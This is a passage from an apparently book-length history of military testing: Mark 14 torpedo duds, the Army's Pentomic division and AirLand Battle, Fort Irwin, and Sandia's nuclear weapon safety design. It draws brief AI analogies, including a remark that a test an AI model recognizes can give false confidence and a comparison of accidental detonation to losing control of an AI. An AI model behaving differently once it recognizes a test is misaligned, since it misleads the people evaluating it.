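Crews now depended on the contact trigger. On 24 July 1943 Lieutenant Commander Lawrence Daspit, in the *Tinosa*, attacked the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a 19,000-ton tanker without an escort. Two of his first six torpedoes exploded, though accounts differ on which two, and the tanker stopped. Daspit moved to an ideal position, about 875 yards away and square to its side, and fired nine more, one at a time. All nine hit and none exploded. His report, quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, describes his eleventh torpedo hitting the ship, turning and leaping out of the water: "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this."

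Daspit took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it. Captain Charles Momsen suggested firing torpedoes at the cliffs of Kahoolawe, a Hawaiian island, until one failed. The third did, and divers recovered it. The exploder had released its firing pin, but the pin's guides had bent, so the pin struck the detonator too weakly.

Lockwood's staff then replaced the explosive in several warheads with concrete, fitted ordinary exploders, and dropped them 90 feet down a wire from a crane onto steel plates. The warheads hit at about 45 knots, close to the speed of a running torpedo. The exploder failed in seven of ten square hits. When the staff tilted the plates to 45 degrees, the failure rate halved, and at a still sharper angle every exploder worked. With only ten drops, the true failure rate for square hits could have been anywhere from about 35% to 93%,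 but Daspit's nine consecutive duds suggest that it was towards the upper end.

The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a square hit the torpedo stopped so abruptly that the pin jammed against its guides, and the spring could not drive it hard enough. Newport had found this problem in the 1930s by throwing torpedoes against steel plates, and solved it with a stronger spring. But the Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots, compared with 33.5 for the torpedoes in those tests. This almost doubled the forces of impact, and nobody repeated the test at the higher speed.

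Few torpedoes hit anything squarely while they ran too deep, and the magnetic feature, while it was on, could set off the warhead before the contact trigger had to work. Until lighter pins were ready, Lockwood told captains to aim for glancing hits, the opposite of what they had learned. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made the new pins, some from the propellers of Japanese aircraft shot down there in 1941. Six of seven torpedoes with these pins exploded against the cliffs, and submarines began taking the modified torpedoes to sea in September 1943.

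### Why the Bureau blamed the crews

Edward Beach, a wartime submariner quoted by the Ohio Center for the Book (2019), recalled that the Navy blamed failed attacks "without exception" on captains and on the men who aimed or maintained the torpedoes. It did so partly because the Bureau trusted Newport's tests. Newport had no competitor to check its work, and its engineers had little contact with outside specialists.

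The reports from sea were also misleading. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor command reported only nine contact failures and over 600 hits in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains hit with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters, which looks like a difference in skill. The Bureau had refused to believe its captains, and some of them responded by giving it worse data. According to Cox, some had secretly switched off the magnetic feature and then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing extra torpedoes.

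Some captains really were too cautious, partly because of how they had trained. In prewar exercises, umpires commonly ruled a submarine sunk once an aircraft or destroyer detected it, and its captain could expect a reprimand. Captains learned to stay deep and aim by sound, which seldom worked in war. The navy's Fleet Problems had encouraged carrier commanders to take risks, but the World War II Database's *Mark XIV Torpedo* describes the prewar submarine force as cautious scouts.

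These exercises treated a detected submarine as a destroyed one, but detection was much easier to survive than the umpires assumed. In November 1943 the *Tinosa* sank a cargo ship and then escaped 34 depth charges without damage, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tinosa I (SS-283)*. The danger was still real, and the Navy lost 52 submarines during the war. But a captain who never attacked was of little use, and the exercises had rewarded captains for staying hidden.

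The Navy replaced many captains early in the war. Cox thinks some deserved it, but others lost their commands partly because of their torpedoes. Timid captains and bad torpedoes both led to patrol reports without sinkings, so the Bureau could always find a case that supported its explanation.

### Missing tests and misleading tests

Realistic trials would have quickly exposed at least two of the faults. The table shows how many shots would have given a 95% chance of seeing each fault at least once.

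| Fault | How often it occurred | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running too deep | All 8 of Lockwood's shots | 1 |
| Exploding too early | 10% (submariners) or 2% (the Bureau) | 29 or 149 |
| Contact trigger failing on a square hit | 7 of 10 drops | 3 |

The net trials and the drop tests used up no live torpedoes, so the price of a torpedo is a poor excuse for missing two of the three faults. Japan also had to economize, but its navy fired live torpedoes at target ships before the war, and its torpedoes were reliable. Germany did not test its magnetic exploder properly, and its torpedoes had almost the same three faults. The German navy court-martialled four senior officers for the faults.

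Nobody had tested the contact trigger at 46 knots. This was a gap that an inspector could have found by comparing the speed of the torpedo with the speeds in Newport's records, and a few days' work would have filled it. The depth tests were more dangerous because Newport had run plenty of them. The engineers relied on a recorder with the same error as the torpedo, and once the Bureau had made the warhead heavier, most runs also used a practice head that was too light. Another thousand runs like these would only have made the engineers more confident. The results also gave the Bureau a reason to dismiss the nets, the mud at Coronado and its own captains. (Repeating a test that an AI model recognizes can create the same false confidence.)

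In 1943 Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until somebody had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle. This rule would have caught the faulty firing pin but might not have caught the depth error, because a torpedo that ran ten feet too deep could still explode under a target ship and pass for a success. Finding that error required a way to measure depth without relying on water pressure, such as a fishing net.

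## The US Army prepares for a nuclear battlefield and then for a Soviet offensive, 1954–1991

In the early 1950s, the US Army began preparing for a war in which both sides would use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. It had no check as simple as Lockwood's fishing net for this kind of war. The Army reorganized its divisions to fight it, then abandoned the new design within about five years. After Vietnam, it prepared again for a Soviet attack on Western Europe, this time mainly with conventional weapons, and those reforms lasted. Magula attributes such differences to how well a force tests a change and controls all the parts that must change together (*The Innovation Gamble*, 2026).

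### Why atomic weapons seemed to demand dispersal

An American infantry division of the early 1950s had about 17,000 men, with most of its infantry in three regiments. It usually massed them before an attack, and a single nuclear weapon could destroy such a force. One officer summed up the problem as "Concentrate to fight—disperse to live." Suppose a bomb disables everyone within a mile, an area of about three square miles. A division spread evenly over 30 square miles would lose about a tenth of its men, and one spread over 300 square miles would lose about 1%. But the more dispersed division would find it harder to stop an ordinary attack and would need longer to gather for one of its own.

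The quotation comes from *The Airborne Mafia* (2025), a history of how paratroop officers influenced the postwar Army. One of them, General James Gavin, thought he had already seen something like nuclear battle. In the Second World War his paratroopers had often landed scattered and fought in every direction, with little artillery and no contact with higher headquarters. Gavin wanted to break the division into units that "you are not afraid of losing to one blast". Matthew Ridgway and Maxwell Taylor, who between them led the Army from 1953 to 1959, had also commanded airborne divisions. Their experience of fighting while dispersed came mostly from short operations against an enemy without nuclear weapons.

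The Army also needed money. President Eisenhower's defence policy relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, mostly by Air Force bombers, and gave the Army the smallest share of the budget. CSBA's *Innovating For Great Power Competition*, a think-tank study of military reform, reports that the Army shrank from 20 divisions at the end of the Korean War to 14 in 1961. Gavin recalled that the Army had to show it could live with nuclear weapons "or simply go out of business". Major General John Medaris, who ran the Army's missile programme, advised colleagues to stop trying to justify conventional weapons and "go with that which is popular".

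In fiscal year 1957 the Army spent more than 43% of its research and development budget on missiles and nuclear weapons, but 4.5% on vehicles and 4% on aircraft. A dispersed division would depend heavily on vehicles and aircraft to bring its units together and keep them supplied.

### Five battle groups

The new division had five battle groups in place of three regiments. The Army called it the Pentomic division, from "penta" and "atomic", and Taylor admitted that the name was a "Madison Avenue adjective". Each battle group had its own infantry companies and mortars, and planners expected it to fight alone if necessary, facing in any direction. If a nuclear weapon destroyed one group, the division would lose a fifth of its infantry instead of a third.

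In an attack, the battle groups would wait far apart while a nuclear weapon blew a gap in the enemy's line. They would then converge, drive through the gap and scatter again before the enemy could strike back. In defence, each would hold an "island" of ground far from the others. Attackers would have to bunch together to get past, and the division would fire nuclear weapons at them when they did.

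Its main nuclear weapon was the Honest John, an unguided rocket with a range of 15 miles. The Army later developed a nuclear launcher for the battle groups themselves, the Davy Crockett, whose larger version reached only two and a half miles. (More nuclear weapons in more hands also meant more opportunities for an accident.)

The planners never solved the problem of supply. An airfield inside an island would be an obvious target for a nuclear weapon, and aircraft dropping supplies by parachute would be easy to shoot down.

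### Imaginary bombs and real ones

The Army studied nuclear battle by holding large manoeuvres with simulated nuclear strikes. It also exploded real bombs near small forces, which had no enemy to fight. In Exercise Long Horn, held in Texas in 1952, a blank mortar shell burst over troops who were gathering for an attack. Umpires ruled that it represented an atomic shell and had put 1,600 men out of action, according to Time's *The Atomic Pinpoint*. The troops had actually bunched together, but the umpires estimated the casualties, as in Yarnell's exercise of 1932.

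The umpires' rules also affected how commanders behaved. Exercise Sage Brush brought more than 100,000 soldiers to Louisiana from 31 October to 15 December 1955. Its umpires did not count casualties from fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion spreads, and commanders used their simulated nuclear weapons indiscriminately. In June 1955, umpires at Exercise Carte Blanche in Germany had estimated that the simulated nuclear attacks would have killed two million people even before radiation took effect. This was also an estimate, but it raised the question of whether an army could defend a country with nuclear weapons without destroying it, which the Sage Brush rules concealed.

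Sage Brush was more informative about movement and command, because the troops actually had to carry them out. It tested ATFA-1, an experimental division with seven infantry battalions and fewer men and less artillery than an ordinary division. The first version had shown serious command and control problems in two exercises that February. The Army revised it for Sage Brush, but evaluators found the new version no more mobile than an ordinary division and no better at nuclear operations.

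The trials with real bombs, called Desert Rock, took place in the Nevada desert. In its report on the first of them in 1951, III Corps warned that its findings rested on very few observations and were not conclusive. In 1953 eight volunteers crouched in trenches 2,000 metres from a bomb at least twice as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and all withstood the blast, according to *The Pentomic Transition*. Eight independent trials with that result would still be compatible with a casualty rate of up to 31%, and this was closer to a single trial because the men all shared one explosion.

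Two years later an armoured force waited 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton explosion, with its hatches shut and its vehicles facing away. It advanced within minutes but turned aside 900 metres from the centre when its instruments showed dangerous radiation. Army planners still expected troops to drive straight through the centre of an explosion if they had to.

These trials gave the Army useful information about blast, heat and equipment, but could not show how soldiers would behave if a bomb surprised them, killed their commanders and might be the first of many. The troops in Nevada knew when the bomb would explode and that nobody would attack them afterwards.

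### Adoption before testing

After Sage Brush, the command responsible for Army organization went back to a division with three main parts. Taylor, chief of staff since June 1955, also rejected ATFA-1, but he wanted a smaller and simpler division. On 1 June 1956 he approved a study proposing a division of five battle groups and only 8,600 men. The Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, had objected that the plan would focus officers' training too narrowly on nuclear war. In July Taylor replaced the college's commandant, and the new commandant rewrote the curriculum around nuclear combat.

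The 101st Airborne Division tried a version of the Pentomic division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, so CSBA goes slightly too far in stating that the Army did not test the design in manoeuvres before adopting it. But the 101st, which Taylor had commanded during the war, was not representative of the rest of the Army. Paratroopers expect to fight briefly with light weapons, whereas the infantry divisions in Germany had to hold ground against tanks. Taylor had also approved the basic design before the main trials. By the end of June 1958, the Army had reorganized all fifteen of its combat divisions. The Marine Corps was more cautious and in 1954 set up a special unit to develop and test tactics for nuclear war, as *The Atomic Crucible* describes.

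Commanders in Germany soon found that they could not manage five battle groups at once over such distances. The radios they needed did not exist. Seventh Army, the main American force there, also concluded that the division lacked both conventional and nuclear firepower. Gavin, whose ideas had inspired the design, said it "was really a mess" and blamed the shortage of artillery. The Army never wrote an official doctrine for the new units. It published no new edition of its main manual, *Operations*, between 1954 and 1962, and headquarters sent back a 1958 draft for complete revision.

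By January 1959 the Army was studying a replacement for the Pentomic division. In the spring of 1961 it chose a division with three brigade headquarters, to which commanders could attach different numbers and kinds of battalions. General Paul Freeman, who later led the Army's training command, said he was thankful that the Army never had to go to war with the Pentomic division.

The Army abandoned the Pentomic division because of problems with radios, artillery and the number of units one commander had to control. Ordinary manoeuvres could have revealed all of these problems, and the trials of ATFA-1 had already shown trouble with command. More exercises would have helped only if Taylor had been willing to delay the reorganization when they went badly. The division's collapse does not show that dispersal was the wrong answer to nuclear weapons, because no nuclear battle ever tested it.

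### Borrowing evidence from the 1973 war

The Army spent most of the following decade on Vietnam, while the Soviet Union strengthened its tank forces in Europe. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, in a war fought largely with American and Soviet weapons. In less than three weeks the two sides lost more tanks than the US Army had in Europe. Egyptian infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with guided missiles. On the Golan Heights, a small Israeli force held off a much larger Syrian one.

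General William DePuy, the first head of the Army's new Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), studied the war closely and concluded that the next one would be short and extremely destructive, that the United States would have no time to mobilize, and that a smaller but well-trained army could win the first battle. TRADOC set out a doctrine called Active Defense in the 1976 edition of *Operations*. It gave the manual a camouflaged cover and made it look like a notebook to emphasize its practical purpose of winning the land battle, according to TRADOC's *Active Defense gives way to AirLand Battle* (2023).

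The 1973 Arab-Israeli war provided much better evidence than any exercise of what modern weapons could do to a tank, but it was weaker evidence of how a war in Germany would go. Guided missiles need long, clear views, which are more common in the Sinai desert than among German hills, woods and towns. The Israelis on the Golan also defended a short front that they knew well, whereas NATO had to defend hundreds of miles.

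Under Active Defense, troops would move between a series of prepared positions as the enemy advanced. According to The National Interest's *AirLand Battle*, they would use precision weapons to wear the attackers down and confine them to a few corridors. The doctrine assumed that both sides would quickly run out of equipment.

William Lind, an aide to Senator Gary Hart, wrote a critique of the manual that the Army's journal *Military Review* received on 7 July 1976, six days after the manual's date. In October another magazine accused TRADOC of trying to suppress the article. Many officers also disliked the doctrine because it seemed to let the Soviet army choose where to fight the main battle.

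War games and planning by commanders in Germany raised the problem that Soviet forces would attack in successive waves, and a defender who won the first battle might have too little left for the second. Suppose the defender has 100 tanks and each destroys five attacking tanks before the enemy destroys it. The defender loses 60 tanks destroying a first wave of 300. The remaining 40 can destroy only 200 of the next 300, so the last 100 break through and the defender loses despite having fought extremely well.

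General Donn Starry helped write the 1976 manual, then took command of V Corps in Germany, where he had to use it to plan a real defence. The planning convinced him that a corps had to attack the second wave before it arrived. In 1977 he succeeded DePuy at TRADOC, where he could change the doctrine himself.

The 1982 edition of *Operations* introduced AirLand Battle, in which ground forces would fight the first wave and counterattack its flanks while aircraft and long-range weapons delayed and broke up the forces behind it. In the example above, if these attacks kept half of the second wave away, the defender's last 40 tanks could destroy the 150 that arrived and have 10 left. Different figures would change the result, but delaying the second wave would still help.

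Kaufman, in *Continuity and Evolution*, argues that the record does not support historians' usual description of AirLand Battle as a rejection of Active Defense. Starry's part in both manuals is a good reason to agree. He kept DePuy's concern with a strong Soviet attack and a small, well-trained army, and changed the part that had failed in planning. It took 13 years and three manuals, the last in 1986, before the doctrine was "right enough", according to *Lessons from the Past* by AUSA, an association that supports the Army. The Army also developed training and equipment to match the doctrine, as TRADOC's *AirLand battle emerges* notes. It had failed to do this for the Pentomic division.

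### The National Training Center

In November 1976 Major General Paul Gorman, DePuy's deputy for training, complained that the Army had little data on how ordinary units performed in realistic conditions. Modern War Institute's *A Clearer Mirror* describes how he and DePuy proposed a huge simulated battlefield to train soldiers and collect the missing data. In August 1979 the Army chose Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, as the site, according to the U.S. Army's *30 years of training excellence*. It covers about 1,000 square miles, and units began training there late in 1981.

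Air & Space Forces Magazine's *All Together at Fort Irwin* (1989) describes the National Training Center at the end of the Cold War. Fourteen times a year, 3,500 to 5,000 soldiers arrived for two weeks in the field, after up to a year of preparation. They fought a permanent opposing force of American soldiers who wore Soviet-style uniforms, used Soviet tactics and drove light tanks disguised as Soviet vehicles. The opposing force knew every part of the desert and could use almost any trick. One night its scouts slipped their vehicle into one of the visitors' convoys and then attacked the visitors' operations centre.

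The opposing force rarely lost, though the Army cared little about the win-loss record. In one battle, which an officer of the opposing force called fairly typical, an American brigade tried to stop a Soviet-style regiment and suffered the losses below.

| Vehicles | At the start | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| American M1 tanks | 11 | 8 |
| American M2 fighting vehicles | 41 | 26 |
| American M901 antitank vehicles | 10 | Most |
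| "Soviet" T-72 tanks | 48 | 21 |
| "Soviet" BMP fighting vehicles | 106 | 60 |
| "Soviet" BRDM-2 antitank vehicles | 9 | 5 |

The defenders destroyed about two vehicles for every one they lost. But the attackers started with more than two and a half times as many, and enough survived to break through to the brigade's fuel and supplies.

Fort Irwin's equipment settled many of the disputes that had troubled umpires since the 1920s. Every rifle, machine gun, missile launcher and tank main gun carried a laser, and soldiers and vehicles wore sensors that detected hits. Each laser was coded for its weapon, so that a rifle could "kill" a soldier but not an armoured vehicle. A soldier who was hit heard a loud tone and could stop it only with a key, which also put him out of the battle. Medics had to treat the "wounded" within a set time or they were counted as dead. Computers recorded every vehicle's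 position and every shot, cameras on two mountains filmed the fighting, and technicians recorded 80 of the 90 radio channels.

After each battle, both sides held an after-action review, a meeting in which the people who had fought worked out what had happened, why, and what they should change. An intelligence officer first explained the other side's plan. Company commanders described what they thought they had done well and badly, and senior commanders went through the same process with the observers and their opponents. The magazine called these reviews "no-holds-barred". Rank gave a commander little protection, because the observers had followed his unit all day and the recordings showed when he had given an order and what his vehicles did next. If the radio tape showed that a colonel had sent an order late, he could not easily blame a captain for the delay.

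The system measured some things less well. Artillery teams drove to where the shells would have landed and set off small charges. Aircraft had almost no laser equipment, so observers judged whether the defenders had shot an aircraft down. Engineers had decided which weapons could destroy which vehicles. The opposing force followed the American understanding of Soviet tactics. A unit that learned to beat this force would be better at navigating, shooting and coordinating its attacks, but would not know whether a Soviet regiment would fight the same way.

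The Army was also much better at training units than at learning from them as a group. Government auditors criticized Fort Irwin's data collection in 1986, and in 1999 they reported that the Army still did not know how much its training centres improved units. Two officers writing for the Modern War Institute later assembled records of 56 battles by hand and found almost no correlation (−0.009) between units' ratings of their own training and the scores observers gave them.

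This suggests that a unit's opinion of its own readiness was unreliable, but the finding is tentative because the battles were not independent, all of them involved cavalry units, and trainers often make the opposing force tougher when a unit does well. That adjustment is sensible for teaching, but it could hide differences between good and bad units, and it makes a count of wins and losses a poor measure of whether the Army is improving.

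### What the Gulf War tested

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. In February 1991, after more than five weeks of bombing, an American-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign and suffered few casualties. An official Army study published in 1993, which AUSA quotes, concluded that AirLand Battle had "survived the initial clash of arms" and remained a sound basis for future doctrine.

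The war did test several things the Army had practised. One of its two attacking corps had come from Germany, where it had trained to fight the Soviet army. Crews could navigate, shoot and keep moving across a desert much like the one at Fort Irwin, and commanders combined air attacks deep behind the front with a rapid ground advance. If the reforms had left crews badly trained or units unable to coordinate, a campaign on this scale would probably have revealed it.

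But the coalition did not face the problem that AirLand Battle had been designed to solve. Starry had planned for an outnumbered army absorbing a sudden attack, under contested skies and perhaps under nuclear fire. In 1991 the coalition was the attacker, with months to assemble its forces, complete control of the air and the choice of when to begin. No second wave of tanks was advancing towards it. Iraq's army had Soviet equipment and, according to Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), followed a Soviet model, but it was not an adequate proxy for the Soviet army in Germany. Even with these advantages, the coalition let much of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force, escape.

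The war also cannot show how much of the victory came from doctrine. Lin credits precision weapons, stealth aircraft, and better surveillance and communications. The Army had introduced its new doctrine, training and equipment over the same years and used them together, so one short war is not enough to separate their effects. Training probably mattered a great deal, since complicated weapons need skilled crews, but the Army had an obvious interest in crediting its own doctrine in its study.

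The Soviet offensive never came, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. NATO's preparations may have helped deter an attack, but its nuclear weapons may have too, and Soviet leaders may never have intended to start one.

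## Preventing an accidental nuclear explosion, 1957 to the present

While the US Army was working out how to fight with nuclear weapons, a much smaller group of engineers and analysts was trying to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Of the dangers Cold War planners prepared for, this one is the most like losing control of an AI system. The planners could describe such an accident in detail but could not stage one, and a single case would have been a catastrophe. No accidental nuclear explosion has ever happened, although American nuclear weapons have burned, fallen out of aircraft and sunk in the sea.

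Crews carried the first bombs with the plutonium or uranium core stored separately, and usually inserted it during the flight. In a crash, a bomb without its core could set off its ordinary explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. This method could not work for missiles, because nobody can insert a core into a warhead in flight (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). From the late 1950s, new American weapons had the core sealed inside, and their safety depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators.

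### Estimating the risk without a single case

Around 1957, military analysts tried to decide how much risk of an accidental nuclear explosion the public would accept. Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that one study used earthquakes and similar disasters as a guide and recommended a maximum chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for the less powerful atomic bombs. A second study gave odds of 1 in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, it gave odds per decade of 1 in 5 for a hydrogen bomb and 100% for an atomic bomb.

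In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman explains, without endorsing it, the principle behind the comparison with natural disasters. It was that accidental explosions could acceptably kill about as many Americans in an average year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. The comparison was about how much risk to accept, and gave no evidence of how large the risk was.

Fred Iklé was a sociologist at RAND, a think tank that worked mainly for the Air Force. He studied how an explosion might happen and examined the hardware at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical systems. In a recollection quoted in *Nuclear Explosion*, he wrote that American weapons had no locks until 1957, and that one airman with access to a weapon could have set it off. People could see that an unauthorized explosion was possible without having an example of one.

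Iklé's report of October 1958 also had to answer the argument that nothing had gone wrong so far. Albert Madansky, a statistician who worked on it, used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a range of possible failure rates and revises it as evidence arrives. A clean record makes high rates less believable but never brings the estimate down to zero. In the simplest version, somebody who begins with no idea of the rate and then sees *n* safe flights should put the chance of at least one explosion in the next *m* flights at

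*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 10,000 safe flights, another 1,000 would carry a 9% chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. That estimate is far too pessimistic because it assumes that, before any flights, a failure rate of 50% was as likely as one in a million. The more useful result is that the total risk grows with the number of flights, even if each weapon is as safe as before. This mattered because the Air Force was about to put many more weapons into the air.

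According to Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), Iklé's *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* recommended locks on the weapons and more use of sensors that would prevent a weapon from firing except under the conditions of a real attack. The report also helped establish a programme for screening the people who handled weapons. These measures all made sense whether the annual risk was one in a hundred or one in a million.

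### Always and never

The armed forces wanted a weapon that would always work when the president ordered it and never explode otherwise. These aims conflict, because any switch that can prevent an accidental explosion can also fail and prevent an intended one.

William Stevens joined Sandia in 1957 and later ran its nuclear safety department. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), he recalls telling an Air Force safety group in January 1958 that a new missile warhead was harmless until it received two separate electrical signals, which the missile would send only in flight. The group replied that anyone who understood the circuits could detonate the warhead with "a handful of equipment", a little time and the intent to do so. Stevens writes that his supervisor, Robert Peurifoy, immediately had him add a pair of switches that closed only under the forces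 of flight.

The Army objected to a switch that closed as the missile re-entered the atmosphere, because the same warhead was going into its Jupiter missile and the switch might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment. Sandia reversed the switches so that they responded to the launch instead. The Air Force accepted them, but the Army never agreed that they were necessary. It did not help that Sandia's staff called the switches "goofproofers". Air Force officers told them that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

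The Navy's W47 warhead showed that the armed forces had good reason to worry about reliability. In a nuclear weapon, high explosive goes off evenly around the core and squeezes it. A crash or a bullet is likely to set off the explosive at a single point, which should blow the core apart without squeezing it enough for a nuclear explosion. Engineers call a weapon that behaves this way one-point safe. The W47, made for the Polaris submarine missile, was not reliably one-point safe, so its designers filled the core with neutron-absorbing wire that a motor would pull out shortly before the warhead was due to explode.

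Stevens describes a safety mechanism that a physicist designed in a hurry. He does not name the warhead, but it is evidently the W47. Engineers tested the mechanism in ordinary air, but the finished warheads contained no oxygen, and without it the sliding metal parts needed more force than the spring-driven motor could supply. Checks on stored warheads eventually revealed the fault, and the Navy paid for an expensive repair. By some estimates, as many as three-quarters of the warheads of one version would have failed in the mid-1960s. The Mark 14 torpedo had also failed because its engineers tested it under the wrong conditions. The W47's fault was harder to notice because submarine crews never fired the warheads in combat and so could not report that they had failed to explode.

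Coded locks, which engineers call permissive action links, caused less trouble. They interrupt the arming circuit until somebody enters a code held by higher authority. Sandia recommended coded controls in October 1961, when allied troops in Europe were about to train with American weapons. It also recommended that nobody ever have access to a weapon alone. The Army's Honest John rockets used a cruder device, a locked cap over the warhead's electrical connector.

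A coded lock protects well against a thief or a rogue officer, but much less well in a fire, where melting wires might carry current around it.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

From the late 1950s the Air Force kept some of its bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of them, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. On one bomb, the breakup pulled out the cords that normally came out when a crew released it. Its parachute opened, its battery started, and it went through nearly all the normal arming sequence. According to two Sandia reports released by the National Security Archive, it did not explode because one switch was still in the "safe" position. The other bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart when it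 hit the ground.

The bomber's breakup and the bomb's fall operated or damaged three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, because an accidental fall from a bomber is physically very similar to a deliberate one. Weaver quotes a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, who called the fourth a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Jones had also found cases in which weapons flew with this switch on because of a short circuit or human error.

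A Defense Department spokesman told the public that the bombs in the Goldsboro crash were unarmed and could not explode. According to Common Dreams (2014), Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said in a private meeting in 1963 that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion in that crash and in another in Texas "by the slightest margin of chance".

In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its five bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat. Wolfgang notes that the bombs' designers had never considered that combination. No list of possible accidents could be complete, so a weapon had to stay safe even in accidents that nobody had thought of.

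On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, in Spain. The high explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off when they hit the ground. Neither caused a nuclear explosion, so one-point safety had worked in a real accident. But the blasts scattered plutonium, and the Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. They recovered a third bomb from the seabed in April.

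Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 with four bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The fire destroyed all four bombs and spread plutonium over the ice. The United States cancelled its airborne alert the next day. The flights had continued after the accidents at Goldsboro and Palomares. Ending them was also easier by 1968, because the country had many more missiles in silos and on submarines that could survive a first attack.

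### One in a million

In March and April 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the civilian weapons laboratories, set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion.

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in 1 billion per weapon, over its whole lifetime |
| An accident, such as a fire or crash | 1 in 1 million for each weapon exposed |
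| The high explosive goes off at one point | 1 in 1 million of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT |

Walske also required one-point safety to come from the nuclear design itself, without any added safety device. This ruled out another W47.

The laboratories had been using "one in a million" for years without agreeing on whether it applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. The United States then had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of exploding every year, the chance of at least one explosion would have been about 3% a year, or 45% over twenty years. At Walske's limit for normal conditions, the chance for all 30,000 over their lifetimes would have been about 1 in 33,000.

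But nobody could check whether a weapon met these limits. By 1968 accidents had exposed 23 weapons directly to fire without a nuclear explosion, according to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013). Even if the fires had been a fair sample, that record would be compatible with a 12% chance of an explosion in each fire. Wolfgang estimates that verifying a one-in-a-million failure rate directly by testing would require tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make for the weapons.

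AI has no agreed limits like these. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI companies are setting their own limits. They contrast this with the public deliberation that they say shaped American safety thresholds, including those for nuclear systems. Walske's standards are a poor example of such deliberation, since he issued them in a classified letter, but they did come from outside the laboratories that had to meet them.

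### What fire does to a circuit board

Sandia's new safety department decided that it could not calculate the odds of an accidental nuclear explosion from past accidents. Its engineers instead burned, crushed and struck weapon parts to learn how they behave in an accident.

The results surprised even the engineers. Wires on opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and a blow could force a switch shut. A charred circuit board could conduct electricity, and melted solder could rejoin a broken connection, so unconnected circuits did not always stay separate as designers had assumed. Weaver describes a "burned board room" where the department showed the damaged parts to managers and visiting officials.

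Ordinary tests could occasionally reveal such a fault by chance. A once-secret accident list from the Department of Defense (2023) describes a test on an inert Mark 17 bomb in which technicians removed some of the arming wires to imitate a faulty switch. The wires that set off the detonators then fired unexpectedly.

These tests were good proxies because they tested a specific belief, that certain circuits would stay separate, rather than trying to reproduce a whole accident or estimate how often one would happen. A single charred board was enough to disprove that belief. Passing a test was much weaker evidence that a new design was safe, since the next fire might burn differently.

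By 1972 Sandia had worked out a design that relied less on predicting the accident. It works as follows:

1. A metal barrier surrounds the parts that can set off the weapon and keeps out stray electricity.
2. The electricity needed to fire the weapon can enter only through two switches called strong links, which stay open in a fire or a crash.
3. One strong link closes only when it receives a complicated pattern of pulses that begins with a deliberate human command. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently in the safe position.
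4. The other closes only in response to the motion of a real flight.
5. A strong link will eventually fail if a fire is hot enough. The weapon therefore also has a weak link, a part it cannot explode without, such as a capacitor, which fails at a lower temperature. By the time a strong link gives way, the weapon should already be dead.

Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a sprinkler that melts early in a fire, long before the steel around it is in danger. The order in which the links fail matters more than the exact temperatures. Engineers put the strong and weak links close together so that a fire cannot heat one and leave the other cool.

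The design also made the 1968 standard look achievable. About 3,000 trials can show that one strong link fails less than once in a thousand accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if 1% of each link's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a manufacturing mistake, the combined chance is about 11 in a million. A single event had defeated three of the four safety mechanisms at Goldsboro.

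Weaver, a Sandia engineer, writes that a proper version of the design can meet the standards in any type of accident. That is probably too strong, because it assumes that engineers have found every way one accident could defeat both links. But the case for the design does not depend on the exact number, because the design removed dangers that the burned boards had revealed and fails safely in many accidents that nobody has predicted.

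### Sixteen years of warnings

Building the new design into weapons took far longer than inventing it. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president at Sandia, signed a letter warning that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed to be retired or fitted with new safety equipment. According to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories, responded with "mostly delaying actions". When Sandia's staff showed defence officials the burned parts, some became so angry that, in Stevens's words, "their comments defied reason". One was Donald Cotter, who now held Walske's old job. He had worked at Sandia in the 1950s and was an early supporter there of switches that sensed a weapon's flight. He and his colleagues took the briefing as an attack on how they had managed the weapons.

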